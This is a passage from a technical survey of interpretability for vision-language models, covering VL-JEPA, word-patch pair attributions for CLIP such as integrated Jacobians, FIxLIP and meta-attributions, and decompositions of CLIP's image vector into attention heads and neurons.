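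An image encoder called V-JEPA 2 first turns the picture into a sequence of vectors. These go into the predictor together with the tokens of the question. The predictor consists of eight transformer layers taken from the language model Llama 3.2, in which every image vector can draw on every question token and vice versa. It averages its outputs and converts the average into 1,536 numbers. A separate text encoder turns each candidate answer into a vector of the same length. If $E_v$ is the image encoder, $P$ the predictor and $E_a$ the answer encoder, then

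$$\hat s = P(E_v(\text{image}),\, \text{question}), \qquad \text{answer} = \arg\max_a \cos(\hat s,\, E_a(a)).$$

For the banana photograph, the predictor should output a vector close to the vector for "yellow". When there is no list of candidates, an additional decoder can turn the predicted vector into words.

The training loss is the same as CLIP's, except that the predicted vector replaces the image vector and the correct answer replaces the caption. It pulls each prediction towards its own answer and pushes it away from the other answers in the batch. Without the pushing, the predictor and the answer encoder could minimize the loss by giving everything the same vector. Chen and colleagues argue that predicting a vector is easier than predicting words because differently worded answers can have similar vectors. For example, if the question is what happens when someone flips a light switch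 down, the answers "the lamp is turned off" and "room will go dark" share no words, but their vectors can be close together. The model trains first on captions without questions and then on a mixture that includes 25 million VQA examples, while the image encoder stays fixed.

The image and question are combined only in the predictor, because the image encoder never receives the question and the answer encoder receives only the answer. The final cosine similarity compares the answer embedding with the predictor's output, so a pair attribution has to be traced back through the predictor. The architecture also allows the predictor to use the question alone, so the model could still rely on a language prior.

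In short training runs, Chen and colleagues blocked information from flowing from the question to the image vectors, but not the other way. Average accuracy on their VQA tests fell from 42.5% to 40.6%. Accuracy was 40.1% with only the first two layers of Llama and 45.5% with all sixteen. These differences are small, but they suggest that answering benefits from repeatedly mixing question and image information, which a plain dual encoder does not do.

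The full model has 1.6 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues compared it with generative models on four benchmarks. TallyQA tests counting, and POPE and POPEv2 test whether a model claims to see objects that are not there. The table gives accuracies in percent, using the best listed version of LLaVA-1.5 for each benchmark.

| Benchmark | VL-JEPA | LLaVA-1.5 | Best generative model compared |
|---|---|---|---|
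| GQA | 61.5 | 62.0 | 66.6 (InternVL-Chat, 13B) |
| TallyQA | 69.9 | 72.3 | 76.8 (PaliGemma, 3B) |
| POPE | 85.7 | 86.3 | 87.5 (SmolVLM, 2B) |
| POPEv2 | 86.3 | 72.7 | 91.3 (Qwen2-VL, 2B) |

VL-JEPA does far better at VQA than the 2021 CLIP models did by matching, and it is competitive with several larger generative models. But it does not lead on any of the four benchmarks, and many of the models it was compared with were already old in 2025. Its GQA result is also close to the 61.4% that Shen and colleagues reached in 2021 with a transformer that mixes text with CLIP's image features. Most of the generative models' figures come from other publications, so the conditions may differ. Choosing from a list of candidates is also easier than writing an answer, except where the answer can only be yes or no.

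In a more controlled experiment, Chen and colleagues trained VL-JEPA and a generative model with the same image encoder and data. After 15 million samples, VL-JEPA's top five predictions included the right class in 41.0% of cases, compared with 27.2% for the generative model. This supports the claim that predicting vectors is efficient, but the experiment covered video classification and captioning, not VQA.

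On the same text-only test, VL-JEPA's answer encoder passed 42.0% of the items with swapped objects before the VQA training, more than SigLIP 2, but only 29.8% afterwards. Perhaps the encoder rarely needs to track word order in short answers such as "yellow". The result does not apply to the questions, which the predictor processes instead.

Many current VQA systems are generative, so findings about dual encoders and VL-JEPA do not automatically apply to them. A generative model usually receives many image tokens instead of one vector, and can use them again for each word it writes. It may therefore answer correctly where CLIP's single vector fails, even if it uses CLIP's image encoder. Chen and colleagues say generative models excel at reasoning and tool use, and do not present VL-JEPA as a general replacement for them.

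Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TrajPred*, adapted VL-JEPA's predictor to recognise actions in surgical videos, such as a grasper retracting the gallbladder. They added a token to the predictor's input for each instrument that summarises how the instrument looks and moves. They also show heatmaps of the cosine similarity between each image patch and the text. CLIP's heatmap is bright in the background, while theirs is bright where the instrument meets the tissue. Their heatmap is more plausible, but the model decides by comparing the text with an average of the predictor's outputs, after the predictor has mixed information from all the patches. Covering the bright area and rerunning the model would better test whether the decision depends on it.

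## 2021–2026: attributing a match to pairs of words and image patches

Once the caption is fixed, CLIP works as a linear classifier of the image vector, so a heatmap method for image classifiers can treat the caption as one more class and show which patches raised its score. This works well for the caption as a whole, but it doesn't show which word a patch matched.

### One number per patch

Grad-CAM can be applied to CLIP with few changes, and researchers have also designed methods for CLIP itself, including CLIP Surgery (2023) and Grad-ECLIP (2024). Grad-ECLIP uses the extra token that CLIP's vision transformer adds to the patches, whose final vector becomes the image vector. As *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* describes it, the attribution of patch $i$ has the form

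$$\phi_i = \max\big(0,\; (c \cdot h_i)\,\lambda_i\big),$$

where $h_i$ contains the patch's features, $c$ is the gradient of the score at the extra token, and $\lambda_i$ measures how well the extra token's query matches the patch. The method uses this match directly instead of the attention weights, because in CLIP's last layer nearly all the weight tends to go to a few patches.

Such a map shows a user which parts of a photograph made it match "a dog on a sofa", and it takes about a second to compute. It can also explain a choice between two captions if the method attributes the difference between their scores.

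The map is less useful when a caption names several things. For "a dog and a cat", it may mark both animals without showing whether "dog" matched the dog. To test this, Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, combine four photographs into a grid and write a caption naming one to four of the objects. An attribution to a word and a patch is correct if it is positive and the patch shows the word's object, or negative and the patch does not. The recognition score is the total absolute size of the correct attributions divided by the total for all attributions, and random values score 0.25.

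On this test, *The Metagame* reports a score for Grad-ECLIP of 0.71 when the caption names one object and 0.25 when it names all four. Grad-ECLIP has no negative values, so if all four words get the same map, each patch is correct for one word and wrong for the other three, and the score is 0.25 wherever the map is bright. The test therefore shows that first-order maps can't link words to patches, but not that they mark the wrong patches. Running Grad-ECLIP on each word as a separate caption would explain the match with "dog" alone, but not the word's role in the sentence.

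### Multiplying patch vectors by word vectors

An easy way to score each pair of a word and an image patch is to compute the dot product of their final vectors. The resulting similarity maps need only one run of the model. However, CLIP's own score uses only the vectors of the extra image token and the end-of-text marker, so a high dot product between the vector for "dog" and a patch vector may not have affected that score.

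A patch's vector can also be a poor indication of what is at that patch's location, as Shen and colleagues suspected. The MaskCLIP method tries to avoid the last exchange of information between patches by passing each patch's features through the final steps as if the extra token had attended to that patch alone. *The Metagame* reports that MaskCLIP's maps were uninterpretable for the two-billion-parameter version of MetaCLIP 2, probably because the image encoder's 32 layers had already thoroughly mixed information from the patches.

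In *Needle in a Patched Haystack*, Zimmermann and Boussard (2025) examined the similarity maps of ColPali, a model that finds documents relevant to a text query. Based on theoretical analysis and experiments, they call the maps "fragile and often misleading" and warn against relying on them alone. They propose instead to trace how a model accumulates evidence from patches, and they provide a dataset that tests whether an explanation finds the right patch. ColPali's maps rest on the same assumption as CLIP's, that a patch's vector still represents that patch.

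### Deriving a table of pairs

Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP models with Second-Order Attributions*, start from the score instead of the patch vectors. Let $a$ be the image, $b$ the text, $g$ and $h$ the two encoders, and $f(a,b) = g(a)\cdot h(b)$ the score. If the model uses cosines, scaling the vectors to length one is part of each encoder. As baselines they use a black image $r_a$ and a text $r_b$ that consists only of padding tokens. They begin with the pair difference,

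$$D = f(a,b) - f(r_a,b) - f(a,r_b) + f(r_a,r_b).$$

The fundamental theorem of calculus turns a difference between two values of a function into an integral of its derivative. Applying it once to the text and once to the image gives

$$D = \sum_{i,j}\int_{r_a}^{a}\!\int_{r_b}^{b} \frac{\partial^2 f(x,y)}{\partial x_i\,\partial y_j}\;dy_j\,dx_i ,$$

where $x_i$ is one entry of the image input and $y_j$ one entry of the text input. Since $f(x,y) = \sum_k g_k(x)\,h_k(y)$, the second derivative is $\sum_k \frac{\partial g_k}{\partial x_i}\frac{\partial h_k}{\partial y_j}$. The image encoder never receives the text and the text encoder never receives the image, so one factor depends only on $x$ and the other only on $y$. The double integral therefore separates into products of single integrals:

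$$D = \sum_k \Big(\sum_i\int_{r_a}^{a} \frac{\partial g_k(x)}{\partial x_i}\,dx_i\Big)\Big(\sum_j\int_{r_b}^{b} \frac{\partial h_k(y)}{\partial y_j}\,dy_j\Big).$$

The integrals need a path from the baseline to the input. Moeller and colleagues take the straight line, as in integrated gradients, and define

$$J^a_{ki} = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial g_k\big(r_a + \alpha(a - r_a)\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha ,$$

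with $J^b_{kj}$ defined in the same way for the text. A Jacobian is a table of how fast each output of a function changes with each input, so they call these averages integrated Jacobians. The attribution of a pair of entries is

$$A_{ij} = (a - r_a)_i \,\Big(\sum_k J^a_{ki}\,J^b_{kj}\Big)\,(b - r_b)_j .$$

Adding up the entries for each pair of patch and word gives a table with one number per pair. A user can select "dog" and display its column as a heatmap, or select a region of the photograph and see how it interacts with each word.

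Integrated gradients can split each entry of the image vector among the patches, so every patch $p$ gets a vector $G_p$ of shares. Each word $t$ likewise gets a vector $H_t$. The formula's table entry for patch $p$ and word $t$ is the dot product of these two vectors, $G_p\cdot H_t$.

For example, suppose both baselines give zero vectors and each encoder adds up one vector per part. The fruit patch has the vector $(1,2)$, the table patch has $(-1,0)$, "yellow" has $(2,0)$ and "banana" has $(1,2)$. The image vector is then $(0,2)$, the text vector is $(3,2)$, and the score is 4.

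| | "yellow" | "banana" | Patch total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit patch | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Table patch | −2 | −1 | −3 |
| Word total | 0 | 4 | 4 |

A first-order attribution over the words gives "yellow" a score of zero. The pair attribution shows that "yellow" supports the match at the fruit and counts against it at the table, and that the two effects cancel.

This example avoids the choice of how to divide a product between an image and a text, but a similar choice arises within each input of a real encoder. If the text encoder has a special response to "yellow" and "banana" together, integrated gradients divides that response between the two words, and the table has no entry for the phrase.

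Moeller and colleagues approximate each integral with 50 steps. They attribute the score to the second-to-last hidden layer of each encoder, because working back to the pixels would take far more computation. They acknowledge that the vectors in that layer contain information from other positions. Similarity maps have the same weakness, but this method does measure how each vector affects the score.

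### How well the tables rank patches and words

Moeller and colleagues ran deletion and insertion tests on OpenAI's CLIP, changing one input while leaving the other intact. They also measured how often the patch with the highest attribution for an object's name lay inside the object's hand-drawn box. The table gives the results for photographs from COCO. A lower area under the curve is better for deletion, and a higher one is better for insertion.

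| Method | Patch deletion | Patch insertion | Word deletion | Word insertion | Hottest patch in box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Jacobians | 16.33 | 24.43 | 1.06 | 1.06 | 79.0% |
| Interaction-CAM | 21.04 | 20.47 | 1.35 | 0.95 | 54.6% |
| InteractionLIME | 20.25 | 20.58 | 1.07 | 1.04 | 34.9% |
| Similarity map, hidden layer | 20.91 | 20.60 | 1.30 | 0.92 | 38.1% |
| Similarity map, final vectors | 23.97 | 16.24 | 1.15 | 0.99 | 21.4% |
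| Random order | 20.47 | 20.47 | 1.31 | 0.96 | |

For patches, integrated Jacobians are the only method clearly better than random. The similarity map from the final vectors is worse than random, so the patches it marks as most important have less effect on CLIP's output than randomly chosen ones. This result, from a different model, fits the warning by Zimmermann and Boussard.

Interaction-CAM uses the same formula with zero baselines and a single gradient at the input instead of an average along the path. It is to integrated Jacobians what gradient times input is to integrated gradients. The gap between Interaction-CAM and integrated Jacobians suggests that averaging is worth the extra computation.

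The table compares only methods that assign values to pairs, so it does not show that pair attributions rank patches better than Grad-ECLIP does. The deletion tests remove patches but keep the whole caption, so they do not test individual pairs. The last column measures plausibility, so a method could score higher in it by marking objects that the model did not use.

### What the tables suggest about CLIP

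Moeller and colleagues then used the tables to measure what share of the positive attribution for an object's name fell inside the object's box. On COCO, the median was 72.3% for OpenAI's model but 49.4% for a model of the same design that other researchers had trained on LAION, an open collection of web images and captions. Five more passes of ordinary contrastive training on COCO raised the medians to 78.0% and 71.1%, respectively. On Flickr30k, similar training raised the LAION model's median from 38.2% to 54.6%. They concluded that the match between words and regions weakens when photographs differ from the training data.

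The LAION model's average share also varied greatly between object classes, from 92% for sheep to 7% for snowboards. After the extra training on COCO, the share rose most for horses, benches, giraffes, airplanes and clocks. Some of the variation may come from the measure itself, because if the attribution were spread evenly over the photograph, the share inside the box would equal the box's share of the area. Snowboards are also usually thin and partly hidden, so even a small spill over the edge lowers their score.

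The tables also have many negative entries. In photographs with two different objects, each appearing once, the attribution between an object's name and its own box was positive in 97.1% of cases, while the attribution between the name and the other object's box was negative in 65.6%. Moeller and colleagues infer that CLIP often penalises mismatches instead of ignoring them. Some of the signs could change with other baselines, though, because the attributions are relative to the black image and the blank text.

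To avoid unnatural inputs such as photographs with missing patches, they also replaced one object in a caption with a plausible but wrong one. In their hand-checked COCO sample, CLIP's score and the attribution between the replaced word and the original object's box each fell in 95.2% of cases. For captions generated from templates, the score fell in 89.1% of cases and the attribution in 74.1%. The tables therefore usually reflect a real change in the input, but for the generated captions they miss some changes that lowered the score.

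For each of three models, they examined about 200 failures in which less than 20% of the positive attribution was inside the box. Roughly half came from scenes in which certain objects usually appear together, such as bathrooms, offices and baseball fields. The other categories were attributions that spilled over the box's edge, partly hidden objects, objects the model had mistaken for something else, and unusual scenes. In a baseball scene, the model may well use the field as evidence for "bat", in which case the attribution outside the box is faithful.

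### What the numbers add up to

Moeller and colleagues present the table as an approximate division of the whole score, $f(a,b) \approx \sum_{ij} A_{ij}$. This requires the three scores involving a baseline to be close to zero. There is little reason to expect this of CLIP. A black image still gets a vector of length one, which is perpendicular to a caption's vector only by coincidence. Training doesn't set the zero point either, because CLIP's loss stays the same if every score rises by the same amount.

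The error could be large. Suppose the cosine is 0.30 for the photograph and caption, 0.20 for the black image and caption, 0.18 for the photograph and blank text, and 0.22 for both baselines. The table then adds up to $0.30 - 0.20 - 0.18 + 0.22 = 0.14$, less than half the score. Shankar, von der Malsburg and Padó (2026), in *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments*, note that ignoring the baseline terms worked well in an earlier study. But that study used encoders that compare two texts, so its result may not hold for CLIP.

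The approximation is also unnecessary. The patch vectors $G_p$ add up to $g(a) - g(r_a)$ and the word vectors $H_t$ add up to $h(b) - h(r_b)$, so apart from the error of using a finite number of steps,

$$\sum_{i,j} A_{ij} = \big(g(a) - g(r_a)\big)\cdot\big(h(b) - h(r_b)\big).$$

Multiplying out the right-hand side gives the four terms of the pair difference. The table therefore accounts exactly for the pair difference, whatever the baseline scores are. The approximation is necessary only for claiming that the table divides the whole score.

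Comparing two captions removes one of the baselines. If $b_1$ is "the banana is yellow" and $b_2$ is "the banana is green", the difference between the totals of their tables is

$$\big(g(a) - g(r_a)\big)\cdot\big(h(b_1) - h(b_2)\big),$$

which no longer contains the blank text. It equals CLIP's margin for "yellow" with the photograph minus its margin for "yellow" with a black image. If a black image already favours "yellow" by 0.015 and the photograph favours it by 0.02, the tables explain only the remaining 0.005. The rest resembles a language prior, since the model prefers "yellow" by that much without the photograph.

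One can also replace the vectors of the baseline inputs with the average vectors over a dataset, $\bar g$ and $\bar h$. A dot product with an average vector is the average of the dot products, so

$$\big(g(a) - \bar g\big)\cdot\big(h(b) - \bar h\big) = f(a,b) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_j f(a,b_j) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_i f(a_i,b) + \mu ,$$

where $\mu$ is the mean score over all pairings. The right-hand side is exactly the interaction that EMAP removes when it projects a model onto an additive one. For a dual encoder with 500 examples, one can therefore compute it from 500 runs of each encoder and two averages, without scoring the 250,000 pairings.

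The EMAP interaction can also be divided among patches and words. No single input produces the average vector, so there is no single path to integrate along. But one can use each image in the dataset as the baseline in turn and average the resulting patch vectors $G_p$, then do the same with the texts for the word vectors. The dot products of the averaged patch and word vectors add up to the EMAP interaction. This takes one integration per baseline, but it avoids having to choose a black image as the baseline.

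### Models that mix image and question first

The derivation requires the two encoders to be independent. VL-JEPA meets this condition only when comparing an answer with the predictor's output, which already mixes image and question. If we treat the image and question together as the first input and the answer as the second, the integrals separate as before. The table then has a column for each word of the answer and a row for each image patch and each word of the question. One cell pairs the fruit patch with "yellow", and another pairs the question word "color" with "yellow".

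The table has no cell for the fruit patch and "color". If the predictor multiplies a number from the question by a number from the image, the table splits the product between the question and image rows, just as integrated gradients split $qv$ earlier. Integrated Jacobians can't recover this pair because the predictor's second derivative with respect to image and question does not separate into an image factor and a question factor.

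The pair difference between image and question still gives the size of their interaction for a chosen answer. Dividing that interaction among patches and question words requires a method that doesn't assume separate encoders, such as one that only hides parts of the inputs and records the score.

### Fitting pairs to masked inputs

InteractionLIME (2023) extends LIME to two inputs. It hides random patches and words, then fits the formula

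$$\varphi = c + \sum_{p,t} W_{pt}\, z_p\, z_t$$

to the scores, where $z_p$ and $z_t$ are 1 when the patch or word is present and 0 when it is hidden. The weight $W_{pt}$ is the pair attribution. The method assumes that the score is a constant plus pairs of a patch and a word, with no separate effect of a patch or a word. In the banana example this is true, and the fit would return the same table as before.

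No code was available for the method, so Moeller and colleagues wrote their own version, which may partly explain its weak results. It ranked words about as well as integrated Jacobians, but ranked patches hardly better than chance. They suspect that they used too few samples for the number of patches. This seems likely, because they used 1,000 samples, while about 200 patches and 10 words already require some 2,000 weights.

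FIxLIP, the method of Baniecki and colleagues, adds the missing terms. For a set $M$ of visible patches and words, it approximates the score by

$$\hat\nu(M) = e_0 + \sum_{i\in M} e_i + \sum_{\{i,j\}\subseteq M} e_{ij},$$

where the pairs also include two patches or two words. It chooses the coefficients that give the smallest average squared error when each patch and word stays visible with probability $p$. At $p = 0.5$ all masks are equally likely, and the coefficients are known as Banzhaf interactions, a relative of Shapley interactions. A higher $p$ gives more weight to inputs with few parts missing, which look more like real photographs and captions.

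The formula $e_i + p\sum_j e_{ij}$ converts the pair values back into a first-order attribution. For a model that needs both inputs, like the AND in an earlier table, the only nonzero coefficient is $e_{12} = 1$, and each input gets a share of $p$. At $p = 0.5$ each input gets one half, as with Shapley values, but the explanation also keeps the pair that produced these shares.

For dual encoders, Baniecki and colleagues save much of the computation by encoding masked images and masked texts separately, then scoring every combination. About 1,450 masked images and as many masked texts give the roughly 2.1 million scores they use for an explanation. This was more than 20 times faster than masking image and text together, counting only model runs, and about 5 times faster overall. The shortcut would not work between image and question in VL-JEPA's predictor.

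The number of coefficients is still a problem. With 196 patches and 30 text tokens, there are 25,425 pairs. For larger inputs, they suggest first selecting the most important patches and tokens. Selecting 72, for example, leaves 2,556 pairs. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) proposes a more efficient estimator. With between 1,000 and 100,000 runs of CLIP, it gave better deletion and insertion results than the original fitting procedure.

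FIxLIP did better than both Grad-ECLIP and integrated Jacobians in deletion and insertion tests on 1,000 COCO examples, which remove patches and words together. Baniecki and colleagues think integrated Jacobians did poorly because they omit single-input effects and pairs within the image or text. For example, if two patches both show the banana, removing one may hardly matter while removing both matters a lot. FIxLIP can give the two patches a negative pair value, but integrated Jacobians assign no value to pairs of patches. The tests measure changes in the whole score, so the result does not mean that integrated Jacobians misstate the cross-modal interaction. FIxLIP also has an advantage in such tests because it is fitted to the scores of masked inputs, and the tests also use masked inputs.

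### Turning a heatmap into pairs

*The Metagame* proposes meta-attributions, which measure how each word affects an existing first-order heatmap. For patch $i$, the method recomputes the patch's attribution with every possible set of words hidden, then calculates each word's Shapley value. In the banana example, the fruit patch has an attribution of 7 with both words, 2 with "yellow" alone, 5 with "banana" alone and 0 with neither. The meta-attributions are therefore 2 for "yellow" and 5 for "banana", the same as in the table above. All these pair methods agree when the encoders are simple sums, so their differences come from how they handle interactions within each encoder.

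A ten-word caption has only 1,024 subsets of words, so the values can be computed exactly, and *The Metagame* describes the compute required as comparable to that of the first-order methods. The words' values add up to the patch's original attribution minus its attribution for an empty caption. They therefore explain the heatmap, and if it marks patches that did not affect the score, they divide an incorrect attribution among the words.

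In an example with two dogs, the method attributes the token "york" to both dogs, but the complete breed name "yorkshire" only to the Yorkshire terrier. It does this by measuring the joint effect of two text tokens on a patch, which a table of single words and patches cannot represent.

*The Metagame* compares the methods on Baniecki and colleagues' grid test. The table gives recognition scores for CLIP and the larger of the two SigLIP 2 models tested, when the caption names one or four of the objects.

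| Method | CLIP, one object | CLIP, four objects | SigLIP 2, one object | SigLIP 2, four objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.25 |
| Meta-attributions from Grad-ECLIP | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| MaskCLIP | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.89 | 0.31 |
| Meta-attributions from MaskCLIP | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| FIxLIP | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Integrated Jacobians | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.48 |

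When the caption names one object, Grad-ECLIP does as well on CLIP as integrated Jacobians. Pair attributions help most when the patches must be matched to several words. Integrated Jacobians beat FIxLIP on CLIP with four objects but do much worse on SigLIP 2, where they score 0.48. This may be partly because SigLIP 2 has no extra image token and combines its patches differently. The derivation of integrated Jacobians holds for every differentiable dual encoder, but that does not guarantee useful attribution tables for each one.

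A method scores well on the grid test by linking each word to the picture a person would choose, so this test also measures plausibility. For one photograph in Baniecki and colleagues' work, FIxLIP's strongest interaction was between the text token "doll" and a patch containing the printed word "dollar". If CLIP used the printed letters, this explanation is faithful, but it would fail a test based on where the doll is.

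### Predicting where people look

In August 2026, Shankar and colleagues used integrated Jacobians to predict human eye movements. In a 1999 experiment, people looked at a scene while they heard a sentence such as "The boy will eat the cake". They tended to look at the cake as soon as they heard "eat", because it was the only edible object. After "The boy will move", their gaze was less specific, since several objects could be moved.

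The researchers took the 18 images from that experiment and four CLIP models. For each sentence, they added up the attributions of the words heard so far, set negative values to zero, and scaled the rest to add up to one. They then compared the attribution to the target object with the average for the other objects. Before the target was named, the preference for it was 0.267 higher after verbs like "eat" than after verbs like "move", a difference that was significant in each model. Once the sentence named the object, the difference fell to 0.033 and was no longer significant. A comparison using only the text encoder and the objects' names showed a weak trend in the same direction.

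This is a harder test than the comparisons with human attention maps from 2016, because the picture is the same for both verbs and a bright spot in the centre could not produce the difference. But the study compares the models with a known pattern of human behaviour, so it provides evidence of plausibility. A test of faithfulness would need to change the model's input, for example by covering the cake and checking whether the contribution of "eat" to the score falls as expected from the table.

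Some of the researchers' choices also favoured agreement with people. They tried four ways of processing the attributions and chose the one that best matched the human pattern. The effect was not significant in any model with raw attributions, and it was significant in three when they kept the negative values but shifted them upwards. They also excluded a fifth model because it gave the target negative attributions at the verb. They regard negative attributions as unreliable, while Moeller and colleagues interpret them as evidence that CLIP penalises mismatches, although both studies used the same method and Padó worked on both.

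The claim that CLIP anticipates the cake needs a further check. In CLIP's text encoder, each word can only use information from earlier words, so the vector for "eat" contains nothing about "cake". Shankar and colleagues rely on this when they run the method once on the whole sentence. But the final text vector comes from the end marker, which can use every word, so the effect of "eat" on that marker may depend on whether "cake" is present. Running the method separately on "The boy will eat the" would rule this out. Even then, as Shankar and colleagues acknowledge, the result could come from a learned association between "eat" and cakes instead of a prediction based on the sentence.

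## 2021–2026: explaining the embedding through its components

A heatmap may mark the fruit in the banana photograph as the reason CLIP scores "the banana is yellow" above "the banana is green". The encoder may have responded to the fruit's colour, or it may have recognised a banana and favoured "yellow" because most bananas in its training data were yellow. The difference matters for a banana painted blue, but the heatmap can be the same in both cases, as can a table of patch and word pairs. Attribution to the input shows which parts of the input mattered, but not which features the encoder computed from them. Researchers have therefore tried to explain the image vector through the parts of the network that produce it.

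### Neurons that respond to a concept

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) studies single neurons, each of which outputs one number, in a convolutional version of CLIP's image encoder. One neuron responds to photographs and drawings of Spider-Man and to pictures of the written word "spider". The paper calls such neurons multimodal because they respond to a concept whether a picture shows it or spells it out.

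They also found that writing on an object can change CLIP's label for it, which they call a typographic attack. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the attack with a photograph that has the word "tiger" written across it. Such attacks are evidence that written words and objects affect the same scores, because researchers change the input and observe the result.

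Researchers usually name a neuron by looking at the images that activate it most. Goh and colleagues found that some neurons behave differently at medium and strong activations, so a name that fits those images may not fit a photograph that activates the neuron only moderately.

### The image vector as a sum

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, explain the whole image vector instead of one neuron at a time. They use the fact that each layer of CLIP's vision transformer adds an update to a token's vector instead of replacing it. The extra token's final vector is therefore its starting vector plus all the updates. Some updates come from attention layers and others from MLP layers, which process each token separately. A matrix $P$ then converts this sum to the image vector $u$.

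The attention updates split further, because each head of an attention layer adds up contributions from the patches. If $\alpha_i^{l,h}$ is the attention weight that head $h$ of layer $l$ gives to token $i$, $z_i^{l-1}$ is that token's vector before the layer, and $V^{l,h}$ is a learned matrix, then

$$u = P z_0^{0} + \sum_{l,h,i} c_{i,l,h} + \sum_l m_l, \qquad c_{i,l,h} = \alpha_i^{l,h}\, P\, V^{l,h} z_i^{l-1},$$

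where $z_0^0$ is the extra token's starting vector and $m_l$ is the converted update from MLP layer $l$. Adding up $c_{i,l,h}$ over the patches gives the contribution of one head, and adding it up over layers and heads gives the contribution of one patch. Every term is a vector of the same length as CLIP's text vectors. The dot product of a term with a caption's vector $w$ is therefore that term's share of the match score $w\cdot u$.

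The encoder also normalises the final vector before applying $P$, by subtracting the average of the entries and dividing by their spread. Gandelsman and colleagues treat both values from the actual run as constants and divide the leftover offset equally among the terms, so the sum is exact for that photograph. But changing a component would also change the normalisation, so subtracting its share does not exactly predict the score without it.

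In this invented example, the vectors have two entries and are not scaled to length one. The text vectors are $(2,1)$ for "the banana is yellow" and $(2,-1)$ for "the banana is green". Suppose one head responds to colors and another to objects.

| Component | Vector | Share of "yellow" score | Share of "green" score | Share of margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Color head, fruit patch | $(0, 3)$ | 3 | −3 | 6 |
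| Color head, table patch | $(0, -1)$ | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| Object head, fruit patch | $(4, 1)$ | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| Object head, table patch | $(-1, 0)$ | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| Everything else | $(1, 0)$ | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | $(4, 3)$ | 11 | 5 | 6 |

A heatmap of the margin would give the fruit patch 8 points and the table patch −2. The decomposition shows that 6 of the fruit patch's 8 points came through the color head and 2 through the object head, perhaps because the encoder associates bananas with yellow. As with iBOWIMG, the result depends on whether one splits the score or the margin. The object head supplies 7 of the 11 points for "yellow", but only 2 of the 6 points by which "yellow" beats "green".

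### What the heads contribute

To find out which terms matter, Gandelsman and colleagues replaced them with their averages over a dataset and measured CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet. Replacing the direct contributions of all MLP layers lowered the accuracy of a large model, ViT-L, from 75.25% to 74.12%. Replacing those of all attention layers except the last four also made little difference, but including the last four lowered accuracy drastically. The experiment removed only what each layer adds directly to the output. The earlier layers still contribute indirectly, because the late heads work on vectors that those layers produced.

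They then looked for text that describes each of the 64 heads in the last four layers. Their algorithm, TextSpan, starts with 3,498 short descriptions that ChatGPT wrote and a head's outputs for many images. It selects the description whose text vector accounts for the most variation in the outputs, removes that vector's direction from the outputs and the remaining descriptions, and repeats the search. One head's top descriptions include "An isosceles triangle" and "An oval", and another's include "Image with a red color" and "A charcoal gray color". Other heads seem to specialise in textures, letters or places.

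ViT-L still reached 72.77% accuracy when only 60 description directions per head were kept and all other terms were replaced with averages. This is limited support for the descriptions, because each head in this model computes only 64 numbers, which a matrix then expands, so 60 directions cover nearly everything a head can output. The descriptions also did better than random directions at every number of directions tried, which is stronger evidence.

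People then named the roles by reading the lists. The top descriptions for the head named "counting" include "Image with six subjects", but also "An image of the number 10", so it may respond to quantities, printed numerals or both. Many heads have no evident role. The list for one of these includes a photograph taken in Spain, a preschool teacher and a breeze.

A stronger test used Waterbirds, a dataset of water birds and land birds pasted onto backgrounds of water or land. CLIP often misclassifies a water bird on land as a land bird. Gandelsman and colleagues used the heads' descriptions to identify the heads for places, then replaced those heads' direct contributions with averages. As a control, they did the same with ten random heads and reported the best of five attempts. The table gives the accuracy for the worst combination of bird and background.

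| Model | Unchanged | Best random control | Place heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 45.6% | 52.3% | 57.5% |
| ViT-L | 47.7% | 57.7% | 72.9% |
| ViT-H | 37.2% | 37.0% | 43.3% |

For ViT-L, the gain is 25.2 points, compared with 10 for the best random control. The 15-point difference is good evidence that the names captured something about these heads, because the researchers used the names to choose an intervention that worked. For the other two models, the gain over the control is only about 5 to 6 points, so the heads' roles may be less clear-cut, or the background may also reach the output through other heads.

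The split by patches gives a heatmap for any caption. On a test that compares heatmaps with object outlines, it correctly classified 75.2% of pixels as object or background, versus 70.3% for Grad-CAM. This test measures plausibility. As with similarity maps, a patch's share does not necessarily come from the pixels beneath it.

### Neurons that act through later heads

MLP neurons make small direct contributions to the output, but they can also affect it by changing the input to later attention heads. One way to measure this indirect effect is to replace a neuron's output with its average, run the rest of the network and record the change in the final output. However, several neurons may encode the same concept, so the others can make up for the one replaced, just as a second banana in an image can make up for one that is occluded.

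Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, therefore follow one set of paths, from a neuron through each later attention head straight to the output. If $p_i$ is the neuron's output at token $i$ and $r$ is the vector that the neuron adds to the token per unit of output, the effect is

$$\phi = \sum_{l',h,i} \big(p_i\,\alpha_i^{l',h}\big)\,\big(P\,V^{l',h}\,r\big),$$

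where $l'$ runs over the later layers. The first factor depends on the image and the second does not. They call $\phi$ the second-order effect. It leaves out the neuron's influence on the attention weights and on other neurons.

In one layer of a smaller CLIP model, replacing all neurons' outputs with averages and rerunning the later layers gave an ImageNet accuracy of 52.3%. This measures the neurons' indirect effects, meaning what would happen without them. Replacing only the second-order effects, without letting later layers adjust, gave 29.6%. This measures what the neurons contributed along the second-order paths in the original run. The lower accuracy does not make the second measure more faithful in general, because it comes from a combination of parts that the network would not produce by itself.

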